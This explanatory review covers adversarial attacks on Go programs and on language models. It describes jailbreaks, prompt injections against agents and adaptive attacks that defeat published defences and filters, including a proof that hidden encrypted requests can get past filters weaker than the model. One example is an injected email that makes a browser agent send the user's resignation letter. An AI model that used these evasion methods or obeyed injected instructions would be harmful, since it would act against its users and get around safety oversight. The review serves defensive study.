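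Attackers can also adapt to search. In games that the adversary won against KataGo at low search, KataGo made its fatal mistake an average of 6.4 moves before the capture. When a fully trained adversary faced KataGo at 10 million visits, the mistake came 8.4 moves before the capture, so KataGo had to search further ahead to detect the danger.

More search helped the program much more against some attacks than others. After the nine rounds of defence, the separately trained adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits, already enough for superhuman play, but only 4% at 4,096. The ninth-round adversary had also trained against no more than 512 visits, yet it won 42% at 65,536. Tseng and colleagues could not predict which attacks would still work against more search. A developer who had tested only the separately trained adversary could easily have concluded that 4,096 visits made the program safe.

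### Whether stronger programs are safer

Some evidence suggests that stronger networks resist crude attacks better. An older KataGo network, playing without search, lost every game to an opponent that placed stones at random, mostly because it passed too early. The 2022 network lost at most 45% of games to any of the simple strategies that Wang and colleagues wrote by hand.

Learned attacks showed the opposite pattern. Tseng and colleagues tested their transformer and a small convolutional network at many points in training, and both lost more often to the original ring adversary as they became stronger at ordinary Go. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the stronger networks, since the adversary had learned to beat a strong version of KataGo and its tactics may not suit a weak one. An adversary trained against each weak network might have beaten those just as often. Even so, the weakness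 appeared early and showed no sign of going away with more training.

The ring attack failed on small boards. The original adversary won with it only on boards of 12 by 12 or larger, and none of the later adversaries' tricks worked below 11 by 11. This may be partly because the adversaries had practised mainly on large boards. But a program that plays almost perfectly also leaves few mistakes to exploit, and such play is much easier to achieve when there are fewer possible positions. Wu considers 8 by 8 Go tentatively solved, meaning that KataGo has worked out most of the best opening play.

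### Whether one game generalises

Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. The programs they beat had all learned in much the same way. Developers of poker and Stratego programs have used other methods, which aim more directly at a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Nobody has shown whether these methods would remove the ring weakness in Go. The attackers could also play an unchanging version of their target as often as they liked. A program that kept learning while the attackers trained might be harder to beat.

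Tseng and colleagues argue that Go should be one of the easier cases, because the programs are strong, the attacker has few moves, and learning to resist attacks need not conflict with playing well. They expect more trouble in less tidy settings if defences fail in Go. There is a little evidence from outside games. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports attacks on a neural network that helps correct errors in quantum computers. Training the network on the attacks cut their success rate from 91.2% to 16.2%, but a newly trained attacker found a different weak point. The network was not superhuman at a task people also do, so the study supports the point about patches more than the one about capability.

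The Go results show that a system's average strength, however high, can fail to predict its worst-case performance. KataGo had been in public use for three years, including as a training partner for professionals, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either of the weaknesses they found. The results cannot show that every highly capable system has a weakness that attackers can find with reasonable effort.

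## Twelve language-model defences under adaptive attack

An attacker can type anything into a language model, and people can disagree about whether the attack worked. In Go, by contrast, the rules settle which moves are legal and who has won.

Developers train language models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help making weapons. A *jailbreak* is a user's input that gets a model to produce what its developer meant it to refuse. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker, usually someone other than the user, plants text in material that the model reads, such as an email. The text makes the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of the user's.

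### What changes when the input is text

*Position*, a paper by Rando, Zhang and colleagues for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, gives the fullest account of the difference. It argues that attacks on language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than attacks on image classifiers.

Attacks on language models are hard to define, partly because they lack a norm bound. In image research, this bound limits how much the attacker can change an image, so that the original label stays valid. A chatbot should not explain how to make a nerve agent whatever the user has typed, so there is no original label to preserve and no natural limit on the attacker's input. Some researchers also let the attacker retrain the model, which would make no sense as an attack on an image classifier, since anyone can retrain a classifier to be wrong.

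"Harmful output" has no formal definition either. Early studies searched the model's answers for set phrases. Most researchers now use another language model as the judge, but many judges count any answer that is not a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is useless. Attackers can also fool the judge. A defence that filters answers with a model much like the judge can get a near-perfect score while the filter and the judge miss the same harmful answers.

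The problems are harder to solve because text is discrete. Language models process text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and no token is a slightly altered version of another. An attacker can compute a gradient for the numbers that represent a token inside the model, but a step along it usually ends at a point that matches no token. Trying every possibility is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 passages of 20 tokens. As a result, people still find better attacks than gradient methods do, so developers cannot simply generate the worst attacks during training as image researchers do.

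Defences for language models are also hard to evaluate. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) points out that a standard check on image defences doesn't work for language models. The check is that an attack should always succeed when there is no limit on how much it can change the input. Automated attacks on language models often fail even with no limit and no defence, so a failed attack is little evidence that the model is robust. Companies also update commercial models without notice, which makes experiments hard to repeat.

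Rando and colleagues warn that another decade of work may produce no meaningful progress. They consider the argument that jailbreaks might be easier to prevent than image errors, because a chatbot could never give certain answers, whereas an image classifier must still label a cat as a cat. They reply that the same knowledge can take many forms, and that a user can break a harmful request into harmless-looking questions. They also say that newer models may be harder to break with typical attacks, but that the worst case has barely improved.

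Schwinn and colleagues agree with most of this diagnosis but see an opportunity for a fresh start. They want researchers to study one kind of harm at a time, on open models, with shared rankings. Some current tests combine copyright violations and other harms in one score, although some developers never trained their models to avoid such violations. The score therefore reflects both a model's resistance to attack and its developer's choice of rules. Rando and colleagues also recommend well-defined sub-problems for scientific work, so the two groups differ more in outlook than in method.

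### Four kinds of attacker

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences against adaptive attacks. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, using static test sets or general-purpose attacks that were not tailored to the defence.

All four kinds of attacker follow the same loop: they propose a text, score the result, and use the most promising attempts to write the next one. They differ in who or what writes the text.

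- **Gradient.** The attacker uses gradients to choose which tokens to replace. The method, GCG, is slow. In its original form it makes 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in all, to optimise 20 tokens. Nasr and colleagues used it against only one defence.
- **Reinforcement learning.** A language model with no safety training writes an attack, sees the target's answer and a score, and tries again, for five rounds. After many such sessions, training adjusts its weights to make high-scoring attacks more likely.
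- **Search.** A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rewrites the best attacks from a growing pool, while another model comments on each result and grades it from 1 to 10. The search stops after 800 queries.
- **People.** More than 500 participants competed online for $20,000 in prizes.

Automated attackers can exploit flaws in the scoring as well as in the defence. Against one defence, the reinforcement-learning attacker earned a high score by repeating a phrase many times, without exposing any real weakness. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked the successful attacks by hand.

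### Why each kind of defence failed

Three of the twelve defences add instructions to the model's input. Spotlighting marks the trusted text with special symbols, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Static attacks succeeded against these two in as few as 1% of cases, while the search attack succeeded in about 95% or more. Both defences assume that a prompt injection works by distracting the model from the user's task. But successful attacks often presented the attacker's task as a necessary part of the user's task, so emphasising the user's task did not help. The third defence, RPO, uses an optimiser to find a protective instruction that stops known jailbreaks. Reinforcement learning defeated it in 98% of cases and the gradient attack in 96%.

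Another three defences train the model on examples of attacks. Attacks found by reinforcement learning succeeded in every case against two of them, Circuit Breakers, which targets jailbreaks, and StruQ, which targets prompt injection. For the third, MetaSecAlign, the original paper reported a 2% success rate for static prompt injections. Nasr and colleagues measured 5% with static attacks and 96% with search. Many of the attacks that reinforcement learning found imitated messages from the system's operator. The training examples had not prepared the models for these attacks, much as training on one-step attacks had given image classifiers no resistance to attacks with many steps.

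Four of the twelve defences are filters, separate classifiers that read the text and block it if it looks like an attack. The search attack succeeded in at least 90% of cases against Protect AI, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and in 71% against PIGuard. The attacker could see each filter's verdict and confidence score, which made the search easier. Many of the successful texts read like routine office notes. A filter strict enough to catch them would also block many real notes, because whether an instruction is legitimate depends on what the user wants, which cannot be determined from the text alone.

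The last two defences rely on something the attacker is not supposed to know. Data Sentinel gives a second model a secret key and tells it to repeat the key while ignoring the untrusted text. If the second model fails to repeat the key, the defence rejects the text. The reinforcement-learning attacker found texts that passed this test but redefined the user's task. The target model then did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as an undefended model.

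MELON runs the model twice, the second time with a harmless summarising task in place of the user's request. If both runs take the same action, such as sending an email, the untrusted text probably caused it. The search attack succeeded in 76% of cases on the open model Llama 3.3 without any information about the defence, because some texts happened to trigger the action only in the first run. An attacker who knew how MELON worked and searched for such texts deliberately succeeded in 95% of cases.

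### What the defences cost the attacker

Eight of the defences target prompt injection in AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where a model handles email, calendars and similar tools. Nasr and colleagues used 80 of its test cases for the attacks. The table gives the results for seven of these defences with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model. The eighth, MetaSecAlign, is itself a model. Success rates are shares of test cases, and query counts are medians over the cases where the search succeeded.

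| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Static attack succeeds | Search attack succeeds | Queries needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

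The two prompting defences made almost no difference to the attacker. PIGuard made the most difference, more than tripling the number of queries the attacker needed, to 46. That is still a small number for an automated attacker, and PIGuard also roughly halved the number of ordinary tasks the model completed.

The choice of model mattered as much as the choice of defence. The static attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, so a static test could not have shown whether any of the seven defences helped. The search attack succeeded in 75% of cases against GPT-5 Mini with no defence, 49% with PIGuard and 47% with Spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues expect that running several searches in parallel would raise these figures, but did not test this.

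As a group, people did better than the search. On 29 combinations of task, model and defence that both attempted, the search succeeded on 69% and the participants together succeeded on 100%. The comparison favours the participants, because up to several hundred of them worked on each combination and the search ran only once. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

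A group of attackers can succeed even when many of its attempts fail. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro with its reasoning mode on, 11.1% of the participants' submissions worked without a defence and only 0.4% with MELON. An attacker who can make hundreds of attempts will still get through, but one whose first failure raises an alarm probably will not. The evidence is noisy, however. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, a higher share of submissions worked with PromptGuard (23.8%) than without it (9.3%).

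### How far these results reach

The twelve success rates can't be used to rank the defences, because the tests differed. Nasr and colleagues generally followed each designer's own test, so the tasks, models and definitions of success varied, and they picked the attack they thought most likely to work on each defence. They gave the attackers ample computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how efficiently. In their view, a defence that can be broken with a day's computation on a cluster of graphics processors offers no real security. That standard comes from cryptography and is stricter than the one a spam filter must meet to be useful.

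They tested each defence alone, and combined only MetaSecAlign with the others. Adding PIGuard lowered the search attack's success rate against MetaSecAlign from 96% to 64% and raised the median number of queries from 37 to 93, so layering defences can help somewhat. They left out systems that fix the model's plan before it reads any untrusted text, because the attack could not have succeeded against them in most of the chosen test cases.

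The four filters read only text. Other detectors look for signs of a jailbreak in the model's internal activity, which should be harder to disguise. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) attacked one such detector, HiddenDetect, which checks whether the activity resembles that of a model about to refuse. Their adaptive attacks both jailbroke the model and escaped detection in 78% of cases on Llama 2 and 90% on Vicuna, two small open models.

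Zhang and colleagues propose a detector that measures how closely a prompt resembles harmless prompts at each of the model's layers. On Llama 2, it caught 95% of ordinary jailbreaks while wrongly flagging 5% of harmless prompts. They report that it still caught 85% under an adaptive attack on Vicuna, but they designed that attack themselves. Several image defences looked strong until someone other than the designer attacked them. A 5% false-alarm rate would also be too high for most products, because a service with a million harmless requests a day would refuse 50,000 of them.

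### A proof about filters weaker than their model

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) argues that there is a limit to how much filters can improve. A filter normally has to use much less compute than the model it guards, since otherwise the developer could use the filter's model for the whole job. The paper proves that some models can decode hidden instructions that no such filter can detect.

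The proof uses a *time-lock puzzle*, a message that anyone can open but only after a set amount of computing. In the version that Rivest and colleagues proposed in 1996, the solver starts with a number r, squares it t times and keeps only the remainder after dividing by n:

r^(2^t) mod n

With n = 55, r = 2 and t = 10, squaring 2 ten times and taking the remainder mod 55 each time gives 16. As far as anyone knows, a solver who cannot factor n has to do the squarings one after another, so extra computers do not help. The puzzle's maker knows that 55 = 5 × 11 and can take a shortcut. The maker divides the exponent, 2^10 = 1,024, by (5 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 40, keeps the remainder, 24, and computes 2^24 mod 55, which is also 16. The shortcut saves nothing with numbers this small, but if n has hundreds of digits and t is a trillion, the maker needs a few thousand multiplications and everyone else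 needs a trillion.

The attacker starts with a program that writes innocent prompts by choosing randomly among possible next words, then replaces the random choices with an encrypted harmful request and a puzzle whose solution is the key. Because well-encrypted data look random, the resulting prompt reads like an innocent one. The model recovers the encrypted request and the puzzle from the prompt's words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter without enough compute for the t squarings needed to solve the puzzle cannot distinguish this prompt from a harmless one.

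The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved. It also assumes that there are a great many possible innocent prompts, and that the filter runs much faster than the model and has no access to its internal workings. The most demanding assumption concerns the model, which Ball and colleagues construct specially to decode such messages. They admit that its behaviour may be contrived, and they prove that such a model exists without showing that any chatbot on sale is one.

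Even a filter with far more computing power than the model fails if the model also shares a secret key with the attacker. Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for filters that read the model's answers. There, the harm itself depends on solving a puzzle, so even a filter that runs for longer than the model cannot recognise a harmful answer. This result applies better to an answer whose consequences nobody can foresee, such as a long business plan with a hidden flaw, than to a recipe for a poison.

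Ball and colleagues conclude that developers cannot make a model safe with external filters alone. The proof establishes this as a claim about what filters can guarantee for every possible model, but it does not show how often filters fail on real models or how much work an attacker has to do. Deployed systems do have a milder form of the same weakness, since a large model can sometimes follow a disguised request that a small filter misreads.

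### Deployed safeguards and the hours needed to defeat them

The strongest evidence in the defenders' favour comes from measuring how much effort an attack takes. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) covers two years of government tests of leading models. The institute's experts found a *universal jailbreak*, one that works across a range of harmful requests, in every system they tested. But the time they needed to find one for biological misuse rose about 40-fold between two models released six months apart. Davies (2025), a member of the institute, says in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that the time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models.

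The extra protection is uneven. Davies reports that jailbreaking a model took about 5 hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content. Models with public weights were 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones, according to Davies. More capable models were not reliably safer. Capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance, so Davies credits the gains to companies' engineering work on safeguards.

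Anthropic has published the most detailed account of such work. Its *constitutional classifiers* are filters trained on artificial examples that follow a written list of permitted and forbidden content. In this case the list covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a new version and the weaknesses in the old one that led to it. The old version checked the user's request and the model's answer separately. Attackers got past it by splitting a request into harmless-looking pieces, or by having the model disguise its answer so that only someone who had seen the request could understand it.

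These tricks make the model less useful to the attacker, because it does worse at a task when it also has to decode and disguise text. On a test of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 got 74.2% right normally, 49% under one such attack and 32.3% under another.

The new system reads the request and the answer together. A single large filter that did this for all traffic was effective but needed a lot of compute, so Cunningham and colleagues split the work into two stages. The first is a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of numbers that the guarded model already computes while writing its answer, so it adds almost no computation. If the sum is high, which happened for about 5.5% of real traffic, a separate language model examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because an alarm leads only to a second check.

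The probe and the separate filter tend to make different mistakes, so an attack that evades one may not evade the other. The theorem of Ball and colleagues covers only filters without access to the model's internals, so it does not rule out a reliable probe. However, the attacks on HiddenDetect show that this access does not guarantee reliability.

Anthropic tested each version by paying outsiders to find jailbreaks that would work on eight questions about such weapons. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as the answer a model without safeguards gave.

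| System | High-risk jailbreaks | Attempts | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older system, rebuilt | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One large filter for requests and answers | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without the probe | 5 | 569,000 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Final version, with the probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version. They found their one high-risk jailbreak after 30 hours, and it did not work on all eight questions. Four of the jailbreaks against the older system had worked on all eight, after an average of 27 hours.

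The reduction in compute is large and easy to verify, but the gain in security over the older system is less certain. At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a system no better than the old one would still yield at most one about 12% of the time. The questions, payments and guarded models also changed between tests, and paid volunteers may not be the strongest attackers. No volunteer found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system without the probe, but experts outside the payment scheme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

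The final version refused 0.05% of requests in a trial on real traffic in December 2025. Some of those were presumably real attempts at misuse, so the share of harmless requests refused is lower. Anthropic had reported a refusal rate of 0.38% for the original system in 2025, but a rebuilt version of that system refused only 0.073%, so much of the improvement came before the new design. Refusals are this rare partly because the filter covers a narrow subject that few users ask about. A filter for everything a company might want to forbid would have to classify far more borderline requests.

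Anthropic designed, tested and reported on its own system. Rando and colleagues accept that layered safeguards have protected users, but warn that secrecy about how they work keeps outsiders from testing them properly. The hours also measure only the time spent finding a jailbreak. Once someone has found a universal one, others can copy it without repeating that work until the developer notices and blocks it.

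## Agents that read text written by strangers

An *agent* is a language model that uses tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a payment system. A jailbreak typed into a chatbot usually produces only text, but an agent can act on what it reads, and much of what it reads comes from people its user has never met. Anyone who can send the user an email or put up a web page can write part of the agent's input. They don't need an account with the agent's developer, and the user may never see the text.

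Many agents also keep notes from one session to the next, as Chu points out in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026). A document found in a routine web search could alter those notes and change how the agent handles an unrelated task weeks later. None of the benchmarks Chu reviewed measures such delayed attacks, so published success rates are a poor guide to how often they succeed.

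### Instructions and data in one stream

Programmers solved a similar problem in databases. Programs send commands to a database in a language called SQL. Suppose a shop's website builds each command by pasting whatever a visitor types in the search box into a line of SQL. A visitor can then type SQL instead of a product name and add their own commands, perhaps to copy the customer list. This attack is called SQL injection, and programmers prevent it with parameterised queries. The website sends the command with a blank for the search term and sends the term separately, so the database never treats the term as a command, even if it contains SQL.

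David C, a technical director at the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025 that language models have no equivalent of that blank. The developer's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's email all reach the model as one sequence of tokens, and the model uses every token the same way, to predict the next one. A recruiter might ask a model to score job applications, and an applicant might hide a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve the application. Nothing inside the model reliably marks the recruiter's sentence as an instruction and the applicant's as data. Developers can add labels and train the model to respect them, but the labels are also tokens, and the training only makes the model less likely to obey the applicant.

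David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that has special privileges and uses them on behalf of someone who lacks them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C thinks this flaw in language models may never be fully fixable. SQL injection peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected them. David C warns of a similar wave of breaches if developers build language models into most software without planning for prompt injection.

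This reasoning rules out the kind of guarantee that parameterised queries give, at least for a model working alone. It doesn't establish how often an attacker could fool a well-trained model, so developers have to find that out by testing.

### How OpenAI attacks its own browser

ChatGPT Atlas is a web browser with a built-in agent that can click, type and use the sites its user is logged in to. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company looks for weaknesses in the agent by using reinforcement learning to train a language model to write prompt injections. This attacker model can send a draft to a simulator, which runs the browser agent on it and returns a full record of the agent's actions and reasoning. The attacker model revises and retests the draft several times before settling on a final version. OpenAI does not show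 users the agent's full reasoning, so the attacker model has information that an outsider lacks.

In one of the attacks it found, a stranger's email contains hidden instructions. When the user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent reads the email, follows the instructions and sends the user's resignation letter to the chief executive. Other attacks led the agent through tens or hundreds of steps, and some used strategies that OpenAI's human testers had not found. OpenAI retrained the agent on the successful attacks and released the new version to all Atlas users.

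Like retraining a spam filter, this process lets the defender respond after deployment, and it helps most when OpenAI's attacker finds a method before outsiders do. The account gives no success rates for before or after the retraining, so outsiders can't tell how much safer Atlas became. OpenAI compares prompt injection to the scams that target people, and doubts that anyone will ever fully solve it. It says it aims to make attacks harder and more expensive.

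### Openings in real products

Researchers have also found weaknesses in products already on sale. ShadowPrompt, a vulnerability in the browser extension for Anthropic's Claude, shows that an attack was possible. It does not show that criminals carried one out, although Chu cites it as real-world confirmation that attackers exploit agents. Brave, a browser company, reported in 2025 that text too faint for most people to notice could carry instructions to Comet, a rival browser with an agent. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) lists this among several attacks that users cannot easily see.

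Another case from 2026 favours the defender. In June, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) discussed a public challenge in which 6,000 attempts at prompt injection failed. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance was probably below 0.05%. Willison took the result as a sign that developers' efforts to train models against such attacks are working, but he advised against using an agent where an injection could do irreversible damage. A more sophisticated attacker might still succeed.

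### What repeated attempts add up to

If each try has a probability p of success and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of k tries works is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 1% and k = 100, this is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. With 459 tries it reaches 99%.

Some recent results include rates for both one attempt and several, so we can use them to check the formula. Most come from tests by Gray Swan, a security company. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the figures for Opus 4.5, and VentureBeat gives those for Opus 4.6 from Anthropic's *system card*, the safety document that a developer publishes with a model. Schneier's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) and TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, report the rest from the system card for Opus 5. The last column applies the formula to the rate for one attempt.

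| Model | One attempt | Several attempts | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% (10 attempts) | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% (100) | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% (200) | over 99.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% (15) | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% (15) | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% (15) | 3% |

The measured rates are all lower than the formula predicts, because some tasks are easier to attack than others. Suppose an attack has a 10% chance of success per try on one task in ten and no chance on the other nine, so the average chance is 1%. After 100 tries, the attacker has almost certainly succeeded on the weak task and on none of the others, so the overall rate is 10% instead of the 63% the formula predicts. Attacks also resemble each other, so a model that ignores one trick will probably ignore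 a reworded version of it.

An attacker who learns from failures can succeed more often than the formula predicts, because later tries have a better chance than the first. The search attacks on the twelve published defences worked this way. An attacker may not get many tries at one person's mailbox, but can practise on their own copy of the same product. They can also send one injection to many people. At a success rate of 0.2%, an email that a million agents read would hijack 2,000 of them.

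### What the newest models achieve

Attack success rates depend heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reports that 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 all failed in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, the success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6% without extra safeguards and still 57.1% with them.

Anthropic's later models did much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in any of 129 test scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample, the true share of scenarios with a successful attack could still be as high as 2.3%. Opus 5.5 came out in September, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes it as similar to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test that the card reports. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring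 hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model released in October, is also much better at ignoring such commands than the model it replaced.

Attack success rates vary widely among other developers' models, and low rates are not limited to one company. In the Opus 5 system card, the most resistant model from another company was Meta's Muse Spark, against which attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 16.5% of the time. The rate for GPT-5.6 Luna was 43.9%. Gray Swan has since published its own comparison, which it says it funds independently. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that the chance of at least one of 15 different attacks succeeding was 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

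The 15-attempt test behind the Opus 5 figures uses 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, according to TechFeed. Anthropic developed it with Gray Swan and the British and American government institutes that test AI models. It replaced an older test on which Claude models had scored almost perfectly. The attacks are fixed, so an attacker who designs new ones for a particular model may do better.

Most developers have published less. In VentureBeat's comparison of documents from spring 2026, OpenAI gave one score, which covered known attacks in one kind of setting, and Google had published no prompt injection test. Schneier, a security expert, thinks that prompt injection can't be prevented in general but that developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases. The figures support his second point, but the most detailed evidence comes from one company.

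### More attacks or more kinds of attack

OpenAI hardens Atlas by training it on successful attacks, as many developers do with their agents. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *PIPETTE* that a larger collection of attacks does not always produce a safer agent. They ran two published attack programs, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the same small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282.

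He and colleagues then retrained one copy of the model on each collection. They tested both copies on 40 new tasks with three attacks that neither had seen in training. The copy trained on the larger collection did what the attacker wanted in 47.5% of the tasks under the attack that worked best against it, and the other copy did so in 27.5%.

Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* points out that this is 19 tasks compared with 11. The 40 tasks were also unusually hard to defend, because the researchers had chosen ones on which simple attacks already worked against the unprotected model. They repeated the experiment with a second model and a second retraining method, and also tried attacks from their own program, PIPETTE. The table shows how many of the 40 tasks the most successful attack hijacked.

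| Model and retraining method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, copying correct actions | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, copying correct actions | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's collection was the larger for both models and gave the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons. But only the first gap is bigger than two tasks, and even a gap of eight tasks out of 40 could be due to chance. The results for PIPETTE's own attacks are more convincing, because those attacks gave the best defence in every row.

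He et al. think that once PISmith or RL-Hammer finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already complete, it reuses the trick on task after task. Both programs earn credit for variety, but they measure variety by wording. RL-Hammer's designers had found that the program could earn that credit by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. An agent that trains on thousands of versions of one trick may learn to resist only that trick. KataGo had a similar problem with the ring attack, since it learned to counter each version separately.

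PIPETTE instead rewards new methods. A language model reads each successful attack and describes how it redirects the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. The program condenses these descriptions into a list of basic strategies. When the attacker produces another attack, the program scores how well the strategies already on the list explain it, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). If the score is E, the extra reward is

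1 − E

for an attack that works, and zero for one that fails. Repeating an old trick therefore earns almost nothing extra, however much the wording changes.

The same score can measure how broad a range of attacks a collection covers. For Qwen3-4B, the strategies in RL-Hammer's collection scored only about 0.20 at explaining attacks from an outside source, while those in PIPETTE's scored about 0.60. Nobody has checked the scores against human judgement. PIPETTE's collection was also the largest of the three, with 8,299 attacks on Qwen3-4B, so the experiment does not fully separate the effects of variety and quantity.

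Retraining can also make an agent less useful. A model can stop a jailbreak by refusing, but an agent that finds an injection in an email still has to use the rest of the email. Training Qwen3-4B to copy correct actions on RL-Hammer's attacks cut the share of ordinary tasks it finished from 61.86% to 49.48%. PIPETTE also includes a retraining method that teaches the agent to check whether each planned action serves the user's request, and gives it feedback on individual words instead of only on the final result. With this method, the model finished 64.95% of the tasks.

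Agents with the full PIPETTE training also held up well when attackers could make about 250 attempts per task. The strongest search succeeded on 92.5% of the 40 tasks against the unprotected GPT-OSS-20B and on 10% after training. Against Qwen3.6-27B, the rate fell from 70% to 5%. But these attacks were not fully adaptive, because the attacker was a small model that learned from the agent's responses but had only general instructions and no information about the defence.

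### Pop-ups that look ordinary

Zhang and colleagues tested attacks whose text contains nothing suspicious. They built 360 copies of pages from ten well-known websites and added a pop-up to each, such as a notice that the user's session has expired. The pop-up's button leads to a page that collects passwords, asks for permissions or downloads a file. The button's link address appears only in the copied page's code, so a detector that examines a screenshot cannot check it.

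The adaptive attacker knew how each defence worked, though not its weights, and could revise a page over ten rounds. The attacks succeeded in about 92% of runs, averaged over all the defences. This is weak evidence of how much adaptation helps, because the original pages already succeeded in 89% to 92% of runs with no defence, and most of the defences barely lowered that rate. Several of the defences had stopped nearly all the attacks in an earlier test, in which the attacker stated its aim openly in the pop-ups.

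Adapting the attack helped most against the few defences that had worked on the original pages. SnapGuard, a detector that examines screenshots, had cut the attack's success rate to 15.9% for agents that receive both a screenshot and a list of the page's buttons and links. Nearly all its alarms came from a check of the page's visual complexity. After the attacker revised the wording and backgrounds, the rate rose to 80.6%. DeAction, which checks each action against the user's task, held the rate for these agents to 74.1% after adaptation, but it raised an alarm in 43 of 60 runs on ordinary pages.

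Zhang and colleagues also retrained one detector on their attack pages. The retrained detector stopped every attack on the original pages, but it flagged 38.9% to 76.7% of harmless pop-ups, up from 1.1% before retraining. An agent with this detector would often stop at an ordinary notice.

The main tests used an agent based on a small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, so the 92% cannot be used to predict how Opus 5 or Gemini 4 would do. The same pages also fooled agents based on two other open models in an average of 84% to 95% of runs. An attacker can therefore prepare a page against one agent and use it against another.

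These defences mostly rely on how a pop-up looks or whether an action seems reasonable, but a browser can also check where a button leads. A fixed rule could stop an agent from entering a password on any site except the one the password belongs to. It would not depend on the pop-up's wording, much as a spam filter can use a network address that the spammer did not write. The rule would not stop every harmful download, but it would protect the password even if the attacker had fooled the model.

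### Limiting what a fooled agent can do

In general, David C recommends that designers assume an attacker can make the model call any tool it has access to, and then ask what the worst result would be. If that result is unacceptable, they should restrict the tools with ordinary software, whose behaviour does not depend on the model's judgement. If they cannot, David C suggests that a language model may be wrong for the job.

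One rule, which came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that while a model is processing someone's text, it should have only that person's privileges. A stranger who emails a company cannot read its files or make payments, so an agent reading the stranger's email should not be able to either. Following the rule makes an agent less useful, because people want it to read their email partly so that it can act on what it reads.

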